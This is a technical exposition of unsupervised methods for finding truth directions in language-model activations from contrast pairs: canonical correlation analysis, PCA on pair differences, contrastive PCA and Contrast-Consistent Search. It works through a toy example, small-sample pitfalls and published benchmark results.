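Call the two sets of measurements views, x1 and x2, both centred. Let Σ11 and Σ22 be their covariance matrices, Σ12 the cross-covariance between them, and Σ21 its transpose. Each view gets its own weight vector, a for the first and b for the second, and the aim is to maximise the correlation between a'x1 and b'x2. Rescaling a or b does not change a correlation, so one can fix both variances at 1 and maximise a'Σ12b. Lagrange multipliers then give

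Σ12b = ρΣ11a and Σ21a = ρΣ22b,

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. Stacking a on top of b turns these two equations into one generalized eigenvalue problem, A(a, b) = ρB(a, b), with the block matrices

A = [0, Σ12; Σ21, 0] and B = [Σ11, 0; 0, Σ22].

(Semicolons separate rows of blocks.) The solution with the largest ρ is the first canonical pair. Each later pair has the highest correlation possible for scores that are uncorrelated with all earlier scores.

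The matrix A has both positive and negative eigenvalues, because if (a, b) is a solution with correlation ρ, then (a, −b) is a solution with correlation −ρ. Hotelling therefore kept only the nonnegative roots and called them the canonical correlations. Dropping the negative roots is harmless when one view is a set of test scores and the other a set of body measurements, since the sign of a weighted sum is arbitrary there. For contrast pairs, however, it removes the distinction between agreement and opposition.

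### The shared subspace and its causes

Bach and Jordan describe a model of the data for which canonical correlation analysis is the right estimator. A hidden vector z of k independent standard Gaussian variables influences both views:

x1 = W1z + noise and x2 = W2z + noise,

where the noise in one view is independent of the noise in the other but can have any covariance within its own view. In the shooting example, z would be the wind. Let the columns of U1 and U2 be the first k canonical weight vectors for each view. The maximum-likelihood estimates are then

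W1 = Σ11U1M1 and W2 = Σ22U2M2,

where M1 and M2 can be any k-by-k matrices of spectral norm at most 1 for which M1M2' is the diagonal matrix of canonical correlations. Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix gives its pattern, as in Haufe and colleagues' work, so U1 contains filters and W1 contains mixtures of their patterns.

Every allowed choice of M1 and M2 fits the data equally well and gives the same k-dimensional subspace for estimating z. The method therefore recovers the subspace of everything the views share, up to a linear transformation, but does not identify the separate causes within it. For contrast pairs, z would include the topic of the question, the right answer, and anything else that affects both texts.

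A two-coordinate example shows how canonical correlation analysis can fail to find the best direction for truth. Suppose the right answer y moves x+ by (2, 0) and an unrelated property v moves it by (2, 2). Both movements reverse in x-, and each coordinate has independent noise of variance 1. The canonical correlations are 0.91 and 0.60. The first direction, about (0.85, 0.53), responds more to v than to y and has an AUROC of only 0.76 for truth. The second has an AUROC of 0.89. The weights (1, −1) cancel v exactly and have an AUROC of 0.98, but their correlation of 0.67 lies between the other two, so they cannot be identified from the covariances alone.

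### Free weights lose the sign

With rival left out of the running example, every coordinate is independent of the others, so each canonical pair uses a single coordinate. The canonical correlations are 0.97 for topic, 0.95 for quiet, 0.80 for truth, and 0.04 for loud. For topic, the best weights are +1 in both views. For truth and quiet, they are +1 in one view and −1 in the other, which turns a negative correlation into a positive one.

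Inspecting the pairs afterwards and keeping those with b = −a works in the example, but with real activations a and b will usually not be parallel. Free weights can also match one feature of x+ with a different feature of x-. If a model encoded the topic along one direction after "Yes" and along another after "No", the method would find a strong correlation even though no single probe could read the topic from both texts.

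A truth probe has to score both texts with the same w. Imposing a = b = w gives the correlation

w'Cov(x+, x-)w / √(w'Cov(x+)w · w'Cov(x-)w).

The numerator is w'Nw/2. The denominator is the geometric mean of the two variances, which does not lead to a linear eigenvalue problem. Their arithmetic mean is w'Sw/2, and using that instead gives the pair correlation w'Nw / w'Sw. Its stationary points satisfy

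Nw = ρSw.

The pair correlation equals the ordinary correlation when w'x+ and w'x- have the same variance. Otherwise it is closer to zero, because it divides the covariance by the arithmetic mean of the two variances rather than by their geometric mean, which is smaller. For example, if w'x- is always −2 times w'x+, the ordinary correlation is −1 but the pair correlation is −0.8. This is desirable because contrast consistency requires the two scores to be exact opposites, not just proportional.

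With tied weights, the sign of the correlation distinguishes topic (+0.97) from truth (−0.80), so one looks for truth at the smallest eigenvalue instead of the largest.

Parra, Haufe and Dmochowski (2018), in *Correlated Components Analysis*, studied the tied problem for any number of views. In one of their applications, several people watch the same film while sensors record their brain activity, and a single set of sensor weights is used to extract their shared response. For two views their equation is Nw = ρSw. They want the component with the largest eigenvalue, whereas a search for truth would keep the one with the smallest, which they would discard as the least reproducible. They also report that tied weights can do better than free ones on brain recordings and behavioural ratings, and attribute this to the smaller number of parameters. Schouten and Bloem derived an equivalent equation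 starting from CCS.

Entering every pair twice, once in each order, makes the free and tied problems coincide. Both views then have covariance S/2, and their cross-covariance is N/2, so the two canonical equations become Nb = ρSa and Na = ρSb. Adding them gives N(a + b) = ρS(a + b), and subtracting them gives N(a − b) = −ρS(a − b). Unless both ρ and −ρ are eigenvalues of the tied problem, either a + b or a − b must be zero. The canonical correlations are then the absolute values of the pair correlations, and b = a or b = −a depending on the sign of the pair correlation.

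### Scale invariance and the quiet coordinate

Tying the weights rules out topic, but quiet still ranks ahead of truth, with a correlation of −0.95 against −0.80. This follows from scale invariance, a property Hotelling wanted. For example, the relation between body measurements and test scores should not change if an anthropologist records stature instead of the distance from shoulder to crown. Any invertible linear transformation within a view leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. The same holds for the tied problem if both views undergo the same transformation.

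This removes the advantage of loud features. The loud coordinate has a pair correlation of only −0.04, and multiplying it by 1,000 would not change that. A faint truth signal would also be as easy to find as a strong one if the noise along its direction was equally faint. The drawback is that the quiet coordinate, with a total variance of 0.021, counts as much as any other. Unlike the scale of body measurements, the scale of activations is probably informative, because later layers apply fixed weights to the activations, and a tiny variation has little effect unless those weights are large.

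Regularisation gives scale some influence again. Replacing S with S + εI is equivalent to adding independent noise of variance ε/2 to every coordinate of both texts. A direction then scores well only if it remains consistent despite the added noise. The table shows the effect of ε = 1.

| Coordinate | Free weights | Tied weights | Tied weights, 1 added to each diagonal entry of S |
|---|---|---|---|
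| topic | 0.97 | +0.97 | +0.96 |
| quiet | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.02 |
| truth | 0.80 | −0.80 | −0.73 |
| loud | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Truth is now clearly the most contrast-consistent coordinate. In this example, any ε above about 0.004 puts it ahead of quiet, so the value of 0.00001 that people use just to make a matrix invertible is too small.

A very large ε causes the opposite problem, because the ranking then depends almost entirely on N. Suppose that loud had an opposite signal of variance 9 and noise of variance 200, so that N = −18 and S = 418. Its pair correlation would still be only −0.04, but it would rank above truth once ε exceeded about 316. The right ε also depends on the units. Dividing all the activations by 100 would make ε = 1 equivalent to ε = 10,000 on the original scale, and this version of loud would rank above truth.

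The usual way to choose ε is to test values on held-out data. Without labels, the natural measure is the pair correlation on held-out pairs. This can show that ε is too small for the sample size, but not that quiet is the wrong answer, because quiet is more consistent than truth on new pairs as well as old ones. Choosing an ε large enough to exclude quiet therefore means assuming that truth is reasonably salient.

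### Any labelling fits a small sample

The discussion so far has assumed exact covariance matrices. In practice, researchers estimate them from a few hundred pairs of activations with thousands of entries each, and consistency is then no longer informative.

Take n contrast pairs and suppose that their 2n activations are linearly independent, which requires d to be at least 2n. Assign each pair i a label yi, +1 or −1, in any way at all, for instance by tossing coins. The conditions

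w'xi+ = yi and w'xi- = −yi, for i = 1, ..., n,

are 2n linear equations in the d entries of w. Because the activations are linearly independent, the equations have a solution. The resulting probe is perfectly contrast-consistent on these pairs and reproduces the coin tosses exactly.

Centring rules out only the two labellings that give every pair the same label. Let m be the average of the labels. The same w now gives xi+ the score yi − m and xi- the score −(yi − m), which are still opposites. If both labels occur, m lies strictly between −1 and +1, so every score keeps the sign of its label. For example, with three pairs labelled +1, +1 and −1, the x+ texts score 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3.

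Burns and colleagues typically used 600 training pairs, which is few enough for this to happen in GPT-J, one of their models, whose activations have 4,096 entries. Under a single prompt, 600 pairs give 1,200 activations. Unless these are linearly dependent, every labelling except the two constant ones fits perfectly. The correct labelling is one of more than 10^180 that do, and the pair correlation does not distinguish it from the others.

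Their T5 model's activations have only 1,024 entries each, so the 1,200 activations from 600 pairs cannot be linearly independent. The result still applies to COPA, a smaller dataset of questions about causes and effects, which supplied only 300 training pairs. With 600 pairs, the centred sums leave at least 425 of the 1,024 dimensions unused, so a perfect pair correlation is still possible, though not for every labelling.

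In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues pool about nine prompts per dataset, which avoids the extreme case by giving roughly 5,400 pairs and 10,800 activations. But the pairs are rewordings of the same 600 questions, so they contain less information than 5,400 separate questions would.

In another experiment, they trained CCS on very few pairs under one prompt. It often did well, sometimes with a single pair, although results varied a lot between datasets. They take this as evidence that the truth direction is easy to find. Consistency can't explain the result, because nearly any labelling of so few pairs is consistent. Something else must lead CCS to the accurate directions, most likely a bias towards directions of high variance.

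Farquhar and colleagues proved a related result about the CCS loss that also covers nonlinear probes. The linear result is narrower because it depends on having few pairs relative to the number of activation dimensions.

### How many pairs are enough

With free weights, the problem persists at even larger sample sizes. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (Song, Schreier and colleagues, 2016) starts from the known result that if there are fewer samples than the two views' combined dimensions, the number of sample canonical correlations equal to exactly 1 is at least the difference, whatever process generated the data. With 5,000 pairs from Llama-3.1-8B, the two views have 8,192 dimensions in total, so at least 3,192 canonical correlations are exactly 1.

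Hotelling's geometric description explains why. The 5,000 values of one coordinate form a point in a 5,000-dimensional space, and the weighted sums of all 4,096 coordinates of x+ form a flat subspace of that space. The weighted sums of the coordinates of x- form another. A canonical correlation is the cosine of an angle between the two subspaces, and it equals 1 for any direction they share. Some of the correlations must equal 1 because two 4,096-dimensional subspaces of a 5,000-dimensional space always share some directions.

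The 2018 tutorial *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* advises using more observations than variables in the larger view for ordinary canonical correlation analysis. This is necessary but far from sufficient. Perfect correlations persist until the number of pairs exceeds 2d if the weights are free, or d if they are tied.

Correlations between unrelated views remain high well beyond that point. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, review what happens when both views are independent Gaussian noise and the dimensions grow in proportion to the sample. With d dimensions in each view and n pairs, where n is more than 2d, the largest squared sample correlation approaches

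4(d/n)(1 − d/n).

The true correlation is zero, so Bykhovskaya and Gorin warn that sample correlations in high dimensions can be large even when two datasets are unrelated.

The same theory covers tied weights. If x+ and x- are independent Gaussian noise with the same covariance, their sum and difference are also independent and share a covariance, and the tied problem compares the sample variances of the two. For n greater than d, the largest squared pair correlation approaches 4(d/2n)(1 − d/2n). Tying the weights therefore lowers the noise level as much as doubling the number of pairs would.

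| Pairs per coordinate | Pairs needed when d = 4,096 | Largest noise correlation, free weights | Largest noise correlation in size, tied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 20,480 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 40,960 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 409,600 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

In the running example, pure noise looks as consistent as the truth coordinate when there are five pairs per coordinate and the weights are free, or 2.5 pairs per coordinate when the weights are tied. For Llama-3.1-8B, the tied case corresponds to 10,240 pairs, which is more than most contrast-pair datasets contain.

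Reducing the dimension is usually easier than collecting more pairs. If PCA first reduces the activations to 50 dimensions, the noise level for tied weights with 600 pairs falls to about 0.40, and a truth coordinate at −0.80 would stand out. In the running example, keeping the three coordinates with the largest S retains topic, loud and truth but removes quiet, while keeping only two also removes truth.

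Song and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off in a simulation with 30 samples and 20 dimensions in each view. Three signals were correlated between the views, and each view also had two stronger signals unrelated to the other view. Keeping five principal components gave the best estimates, because PCA had to retain the two stronger signals to reach the three correlated ones. The estimated correlations were too low with fewer components and too high with more. Song and colleagues also prove that keeping more components never lowers any sample canonical correlation, so a rise in correlation is not a reason to keep more.

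Held-out pairs provide a further check that needs no labels. A probe that has only fitted coin tosses generally won't give opposite scores to the two texts of a new pair, so the correlation between the two scores will move away from −1. Researchers who report contrast consistency should measure it on questions the probe was not fitted to, not just on new wordings of the old ones.

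## PCA on pair differences and contrastive PCA

Canonical correlation analysis does not account for how large a feature is, so a tiny coordinate such as quiet can outrank truth. Principal component analysis has the opposite bias, because it ranks directions by variance alone. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between paired activations as a simple alternative to CCS, and called the method contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component (CRC-TPC). Contrastive PCA, a method from exploratory statistics, also subtracts the variance of a second dataset. Applied to contrast pairs, it can rank directions by variance, by consistency, or by a balance of the two.

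### The top principal component of the differences

CRC-TPC centres x+ and x− separately and computes one difference x+ − x− for each question. It then finds the unit vector w along which the differences have the largest variance. Questions whose differences have a positive projection onto w form one group, and the rest form the other. If the method works, one group contains the questions whose answer is "Yes".

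The differences have covariance matrix S − N, so w maximises

w'(S − N)w = w'Sw − w'Nw, subject to w'w = 1.

The term −w'Nw rewards contrast consistency, but w'Sw rewards variance of any kind, including noise that the two texts do not share. The objective equals w'Sw(1 − ρ), where ρ is the pair correlation along w. A perfectly consistent direction (ρ = −1) therefore scores only twice as high as an uncorrelated direction (ρ = 0) with the same variance. Even if the truth direction is perfectly consistent, an irrelevant, uncorrelated direction will score higher if it has more than twice the total variance.

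In the running example, loud scores 52, truth 18, topic 2 and quiet 0.041, so CRC-TPC picks loud and answers half the questions correctly. It does avoid topic, which the subtraction nearly cancels, and quiet, which is too small to matter. It also needs no matrix inverse and does not produce the many tied solutions that make the pair correlation useless in small samples.

CRC-TPC was nearly as accurate as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Its accuracy averaged 70.1% across five models and ten datasets, compared with 71.2% for CCS and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Answers taken directly from the models' outputs, after a correction to balance the two options, were 67.2% accurate. Burns and colleagues conclude that truth often lies along a high-variance direction of the differences. These averages exclude a sixth model, T0, because its training data included nine of the ten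 datasets. On T0, CRC-TPC reached only 65.3%, but logistic regression reached 90.5%.

### Searching for two clusters

Burns and colleagues point out a drawback of ranking directions by variance. One could shrink a direction in one layer and enlarge the next layer's weights to compensate. The network would behave exactly as before, but the top principal component could change. Their second variant, bimodal salience search, therefore ignores scale. Writing c for a difference x+ − x-, it minimises

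[Var(w'c where w'c < 0) + Var(w'c where w'c ≥ 0)] / Var(w'c).

This ratio is small when the scores form two tight groups on either side of zero. It resembles Fisher's criterion, but with the scores grouped by sign instead of by label. Since the grouping depends on w, the minimisation is not an eigenvalue problem. Burns and colleagues use gradient descent from several random starting directions and keep the result with the lowest ratio.

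For a Gaussian coordinate, the ratio is 2(1 − 2/π), or about 0.73, whatever the variance. For the truth coordinate, where the differences cluster around +4 and −4, it is 0.22, so the search finds truth if topic, loud and quiet are Gaussian. If rival is added, the search finds it instead, because its differences cluster around +6 and −6 and its ratio is 0.11. The search would find quiet if quiet's signal took only two values, because its ratio would then be 0.05. When there are fewer pairs than dimensions, the ratio can usually reach zero for almost any labelling, just as the pair correlation can reach −1.

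Bimodal search averaged 70.2% on the five models, almost the same as CRC-TPC, but on T0 it reached 79.0%, nearly 14 points higher than CRC-TPC. A high-variance direction unrelated to truth in T0's activations would explain this difference, since CRC-TPC would select that direction, while bimodal search ignores scale.

### Failures at the full stop

Schouten and Bloem found clearer examples of CRC-TPC picking the wrong component. They tested it on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, reading the activations at either the answer word or the full stop after it. They also measured how well each of the first five principal components of the differences classified the statements. The table shows three datasets: statements about which country a city is in, the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and comparisons between numbers.

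| Dataset | First component, answer word | First component, full stop | Best of the first five, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 99% | 51% | 97% (second) |
| amazon | 94% | 53% | 92% (second) |
| comparisons | 100% | 56% | 94% (fourth) |

At the full stop, the first component's accuracy was close to chance on all three datasets, while a later component was highly accurate. Truth was therefore linearly readable, but not along the direction of largest variance. On four other datasets, the first component still scored between 81% and 99% at the full stop. Moving from the answer word to the full stop can apparently reduce truth's share of the variance, though not in every dataset.

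Finding the best component, as in the last column of the table, requires labels. Accuracy also does not show what the first component represents. It could be like loud, with large variance and little consistency, or like rival, with large variance and high consistency. The distinction matters because subtracting background variance can remove loud but does not remove rival with the obvious choice of background.

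### Contrastive PCA

Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, start from two datasets. The target contains the pattern of interest together with other variation, and the background contains only the other variation. If their covariance matrices are A and B, the method maximises

w'Aw − αw'Bw, subject to w'w = 1,

and the solution is the top eigenvector of A − αB. The number α sets how heavily to penalise background variance. At α = 0 the method is ordinary PCA on the target. As α grows, it moves towards directions in which the background hardly varies.

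In one demonstration, Abid and colleagues used 5,000 small images, each a handwritten 0 or 1 superimposed on a photograph of grass. The first two ordinary principal components mostly reflected the grass, and the two digits overlapped when plotted along them. With 5,000 other photographs of grass as the background and α set to 2, the images formed two clusters, one for each digit, and the leading contrastive component put most of its weight on pixels in the middle of the image, where the digits are. Photographs of bicycles or the sky worked about as well as grass, so the background needs only a roughly similar covariance structure.

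A theorem in the same paper states that the top components for all positive values of α are exactly the most contrastive directions. A direction is most contrastive if no other direction has at least as much target variance and no more background variance, with one of the two strictly better. If the coordinates are independent, one can plot each as a point, with background variance on the horizontal axis and target variance on the vertical axis. Only coordinates at corners of the upper-left edge of the points' convex hull can be the unique top component. The top component changes between neighbouring corners when α equals the slope of the line joining them.

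### Varying α on contrast pairs

For contrast pairs, a natural target is the set of differences, with covariance S − N, and a natural background is S, the total variance of the original activations. The matrix is then

(S − N) − αS = (1 − α)S − N.

CRC-TPC is the case α = 0. At α = 1 the S terms cancel, leaving −N. Schouten and Bloem call this method difference-relative contrast (DRC). The table gives each coordinate's value in the running example without a rival.

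| α | truth | topic | loud | quiet | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 2 | 52 | 0.041 | loud |
| 0.5 | 13 | −35 | 27 | 0.031 | loud |
| 1 | 8 | −72 | 2 | 0.020 | truth |
| 1.5 | 3 | −109 | −23 | 0.010 | truth |
| 1.9 | −1 | −139 | −43 | 0.001 | quiet |

The truth coordinate's score passes the loud coordinate's when 18 − 10α = 52 − 50α, which gives α = 34/40 = 0.85. The quiet coordinate's score passes truth's when 18 − 10α = 0.041 − 0.021α, which gives α = 17.959/9.979, or about 1.80. The method picks truth between these values. Below 0.85 it penalises variance too little and picks loud, and above 1.80 it penalises variance so heavily that it picks quiet, which has the least.

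An α above 2 is never useful with this background. The variance of the differences along any direction is at most twice w'Sw, so for α above 2 every direction with any variance has a negative score. If the activations have more dimensions than the data span, the highest-scoring direction is then one with no variance, which has a score of zero.

The useful range of α also depends on the choice of background. If the background is the sums x+ + x-, with covariance S + N, the matrix becomes (1 − α)S − (1 + α)N. Up to a constant factor, this is the same family of matrices with a different scale for α, and the truth direction now ranks first for α from about 0.74 to 8.98. A recommended value of α is therefore of little use unless the background is also specified.

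### Ratios in place of differences

Several later methods divide the two variances instead of subtracting them, with the aim of avoiding the choice of α. *DPCA* (Wang, Chen and Giannakis, 2017) maximises w'Aw / w'Bw, which leads to the generalized eigenvalue problem Aw = λBw. It shows that the solution is the same as that of contrastive PCA when α equals the largest eigenvalue. *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II* (Jackson, Carilli and Pachter, 2026) extends this formulation to spatial data and to data made up of curves.

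With S − N as the target and S as the background, the ratio is 1 − ρ, which is 1.95 for quiet, 1.80 for truth, 1.04 for loud and 0.03 for topic. The ratio method therefore ranks directions by pair correlation and picks quiet, just as canonical correlation analysis with tied weights does. It also requires an invertible background, so it has all the earlier problems with small samples.

de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, propose a symmetric version that maximises w'(A − B)w / w'(A + B)w. This treats the two datasets equally. If A is the covariance of the differences and B that of the sums, then A − B = −2N and A + B = 2S, so the ratio is exactly −ρ. Here, too, removing α amounts to deciding that variance should not count.

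A compromise comes from Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues (2022), in *An Online Algorithm for Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*. Their method, cPCA*, uses the ratio

w'Aw / w'[(1 − β)I + βB]w,

where β runs from 0 to 1. At β = 0 it is ordinary PCA, and at β = 1 it is the pure ratio. Intermediate values have the same effect as adding εI to B, the regularisation described earlier, with ε = (1 − β)/β. On images of digits and on protein measurements from mice, Golkar and colleagues found that a much wider range of settings worked for β than for α.

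The running example shows the same advantage. The method selects the truth direction for β between 0.08 and 0.998, over 90% of the possible values. If α is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as Golkar and colleagues do, the method selects truth only from 0.46 to 0.64. But β, like ε, depends on the units. Dividing every activation by 100 would raise the lower limit of its range from 0.08 to 0.9989, so nearly every setting would select the loud direction, while the range for α would not change.

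### A probabilistic version

Li, Jones and Engelhardt (2021), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, replace the variances with likelihoods. Their model generates each data point from a few hidden Gaussian causes plus noise of equal variance in every coordinate. They choose the parameters that maximise

p(target) / p^γ,

so a good model makes the target data likely and the background data unlikely. With n target points and m background points, the best directions are again the top eigenvectors of A − αB, where α = γm/n. The probabilistic version therefore finds the same directions as contrastive PCA, but it allows fewer values of α. The solution requires α to be below 1 and the estimated noise variance to be positive.

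Li and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A score of 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. For digits on grass, the score was 0.007 without a background dataset and 0.33 with one. On the mouse data, the probabilistic version's best score was 0.404, slightly below the 0.425 of ordinary contrastive PCA, but it did better than contrastive PCA when Li and colleagues added a lot of noise to the data.

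For contrast pairs, the restriction on α can exclude the right answer. If the model has one hidden cause and S is the background, the noise variance in the running example is positive only for α below about 0.24, where the method still picks the loud direction. Topic has a variance of 74 in the background and only 2 in the target, so even a modest α makes its contribution strongly negative and the estimated noise variance falls below zero. The model suits backgrounds that resemble the target except for a missing pattern, and S does not resemble the differences in this way.

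### Choosing α without labels

Abid and colleagues try 40 values of α, spaced logarithmically from 0.1 to 1,000. They group the values that give similar subspaces and show the user one plot for each group. With S as the background, the 27 values above 2 are useless, and only three (1.06, 1.34 and 1.70) fall in the range where truth is the top direction. Even if the procedure plots one of these three, the user still has to recognise the right plot.

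de Oliveira and colleagues show how misleading such plots can be. Their target was a set of photographs of happy and angry faces, and their background was neutral photographs of the same people. The automatic procedure suggested α = 0.2 and α = 1.7. At 1.7 the faces separated by expression, which was the correct answer. At 0.2 they formed cleaner clusters, but by skin colour. de Oliveira and colleagues say that without labels they could easily have believed the wrong result.

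Measures computed from the pairs do not settle the choice either. In the running example, the winner's pair correlation goes from −0.04 to −0.80 to −0.95 as α increases. The most consistent winner is quiet, but the winner with the most variance is loud.

In a simple model where the target is signal plus noise and the background is noise alone, α = 1 is right, because subtracting the background covariance from the target covariance leaves only the signal covariance. But Golkar and colleagues observed that larger values often work better in practice, and knew of no theory that explained this. One possible explanation is sampling error, which de Oliveira and colleagues studied. Estimates of large variances have large errors, which can exceed a real difference between target and background in a coordinate with smaller variance. Raising α penalises high-variance directions and can offset the error,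 but the right value may be hard to find. In one of their simulations, α = 2.6 gave the correct answer, but 2.2 and 3.0 did not.

The same problem affects contrast pairs. Suppose the running example had 100 independent coordinates like loud and only 600 pairs. At α = 1, the exact value for each of these coordinates is 2, but by random-matrix theory their best combination would have a value of about 30 in the sample, far above the value of 8 for truth. Reducing the activations with PCA first would not help much, because PCA would keep the loud coordinates.

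### What the background must contain to remove a rival

Adding rival to the running example makes truth unreachable for every α when the background is S. The value for rival is 38 − 20α, which exceeds the value for loud when α is above 0.47 and the value for quiet when α is below 1.90. This range includes every α at which truth previously had the largest value. Truth would pass rival only at α = 2, where quiet already exceeds both. In terms of the theorem, truth is no longer at a corner of the edge.

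Removing the rival property requires a different background, in which that property varies as it does in the target but truth does not. *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis* (Abid, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) states the general requirement that the background should not contain the patterns of interest. For contrast pairs, the background is therefore a second set of pairs whose two members differ in the rival property but are both true or both false. If the rival property were the pleasantness of an answer, each background pair would contain a pleasant and an unpleasant answer with the same truth value.

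Suppose the differences in these background pairs have the same statistics as before, except that the truth coordinate contains only noise. The background variances are then 38 for rival, 52 for loud and 2 for truth. Contrastive PCA ranks truth first for α between 0.68 and about 9.2, even with rival present. At α = 1 the subtraction leaves 16, the squared step from false to true, on truth and zero everywhere else. Separating that term from the rest of S − N previously required labels.

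This advantage is smaller if the background mistakenly includes pairs that differ in truth. If half of its pairs do, the truth coordinate has a background variance of 10, and the useful range of α shrinks to between 0.81 and 1.80. If all of them do, the background is the same as the target, and no α picks out truth.

Building a background dataset from pairs of statements with the same truth value requires some knowledge of the answers, which reintroduces a form of supervision. One could instead use statements about invented people, for which the model presumably has no truth value to represent, but this works only if the rival feature behaves the same way in those statements as in the target data. A rival feature such as "what most people believe" is harder to remove. Known misconceptions could supply pairs of false statements in which only one is widely believed, but nobody can write such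 pairs for errors that people have not yet noticed.

With several rivals, one can use a separate background for each. Tu, Foss and Zhao (2021), in *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset*, maximise the target variance subject to a limit on the variance in every background. The solution is the top eigenvector of A − α1B1 − α2B2 − ..., where the limits, not the user, determine the weights. On photographs of frightened faces, they found that keeping the backgrounds for other emotions separate worked better than pooling them. Their method first scales each feature to unit variance in every dataset, which removes information that may matter for contrast pairs. In the running example, where the coordinates are independent, this scaling would turn every covariance matrix into the identity, so all directions would score equally.

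### Signals that are not variance

All these methods compare variances, so they cannot find a signal that centring removes when the answers are unbalanced. With S as the background and rival left out, the range of α that finds truth shrinks to between 0.98 and 1.59 when "Yes" is the right answer to 90% of the questions. When "Yes" is always right, no background can recover truth.

Centring can cause the same loss when labels are available. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) applies PCA to pair differences and describes centring them before taking the first component. It sets the sign with labelled examples, and notes that the difference of class means has often recovered directions better than PCA. The order of subtraction may be part of the reason. If every difference is the correct member minus the incorrect one, their mean is the average step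 from incorrect to correct, and centring removes it. In the running example, this would cut the variance along truth from 18 to 2. Reversing a random half of the differences before centring would preserve the step's contribution to the variance, but would lose the sign again.

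## Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains a small classifier by gradient descent instead of solving for a direction in one matrix computation. The loss is low when the classifier gives confident and opposite answers to the two texts of a contrast pair. In 2022, Burns and colleagues found that CCS answered questions somewhat more accurately than the outputs of the same language models, and they attributed this to the logical structure of truth. Later experiments suggest that much of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs themselves and from a side effect of the loss, which pulls the classifier towards directions of high variance.

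### The probe and its two losses

CCS starts from the centred activations x+ and x-. The probe turns an activation into a probability that the text is true,

p(x) = σ(w'x + b), with σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

CCS learns only the weights w and the bias b, which is a constant offset. Write p+ and p- for the probabilities of the two texts in a pair. The consistency loss is

(p+ + p- − 1)²,

which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so Burns and colleagues add a confidence loss,

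min(p+, p-)²,

which is small only if at least one of the two texts has a probability near zero. The confidence loss has a trivial solution of its own, a probability of zero for every text, but the consistency loss penalises it. CCS minimises the sum of the two losses, averaged over all pairs. A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 contributes 0 + 0.01, while a pair with 0.9 and 0.8 contributes 0.49 + 0.64.

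A probe that always returns the same p, whatever its input, has a loss of p² + (2p − 1)². The minimum is 0.2, at p = 0.4. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) uses this minimum as a benchmark, since a probe with a loss above 0.2 on new pairs is less consistent and confident than a constant probe.

Different starting points can lead to different probes, so Burns and colleagues train ten times, each time starting from a random w of length 1 and running the optimiser for 1,000 passes over the data. They then keep the probe with the lowest loss, which they can identify without labels.

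Both p+ and 1 − p- estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes". CCS averages them and answers "Yes" if the average is above 0.5. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) show in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that the average is above 0.5 exactly when p+ is greater than p-, which happens exactly when w'(x+ − x-) is positive. The bias therefore has no effect on the answer, and true and false texts don't have to lie on opposite sides of a fixed boundary.

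Fry and colleagues also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. They trained CCS probes on both halves of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the encoder probe was more confident but was right only 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the decoder probe.

### Using conjunctions to fix the sign

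Like the eigenvalue methods, CCS leaves the sign of w open. Burns and colleagues propose settling it with conjunctions. Suppose that the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22+59=237" in different groups. If the grouping is correct, exactly one of the statements is true. Joining them with "and" then gives a false statement, so the group the probe puts it in must be the false group.

This requires a model that can evaluate compound statements, and centring a batch removes the truth signal if every compound question in it has the answer "No". One way to keep the signal is to join statements at random. If half of the statements are true, about a quarter of the conjunctions will be, so the smaller group contains the true conjunctions.

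*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang) later used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. The software package described in *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) handles the sign with Platt scaling, which multiplies the score by one learned number and adds another. This is useful in practice, but Platt scaling normally needs labelled examples, so it doesn't solve the problem of setting the sign without supervision.

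### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, entailment, story completion, general questions and common sense. They compared CCS with logistic regression trained on labels and with "calibrated zero-shot" answers, which are the models' own outputs after balancing.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
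| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The mean again leaves out T0, which was trained on most of the datasets. The four-point advantage over zero-shot answers comes largely from T5, where CCS gained 12.7 points. The average gain on the other four models was just under two points. CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt. Its standard deviation was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot answers.

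*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail when one answer is correct more often than the other in the training set, as one would expect from the effect of centring.

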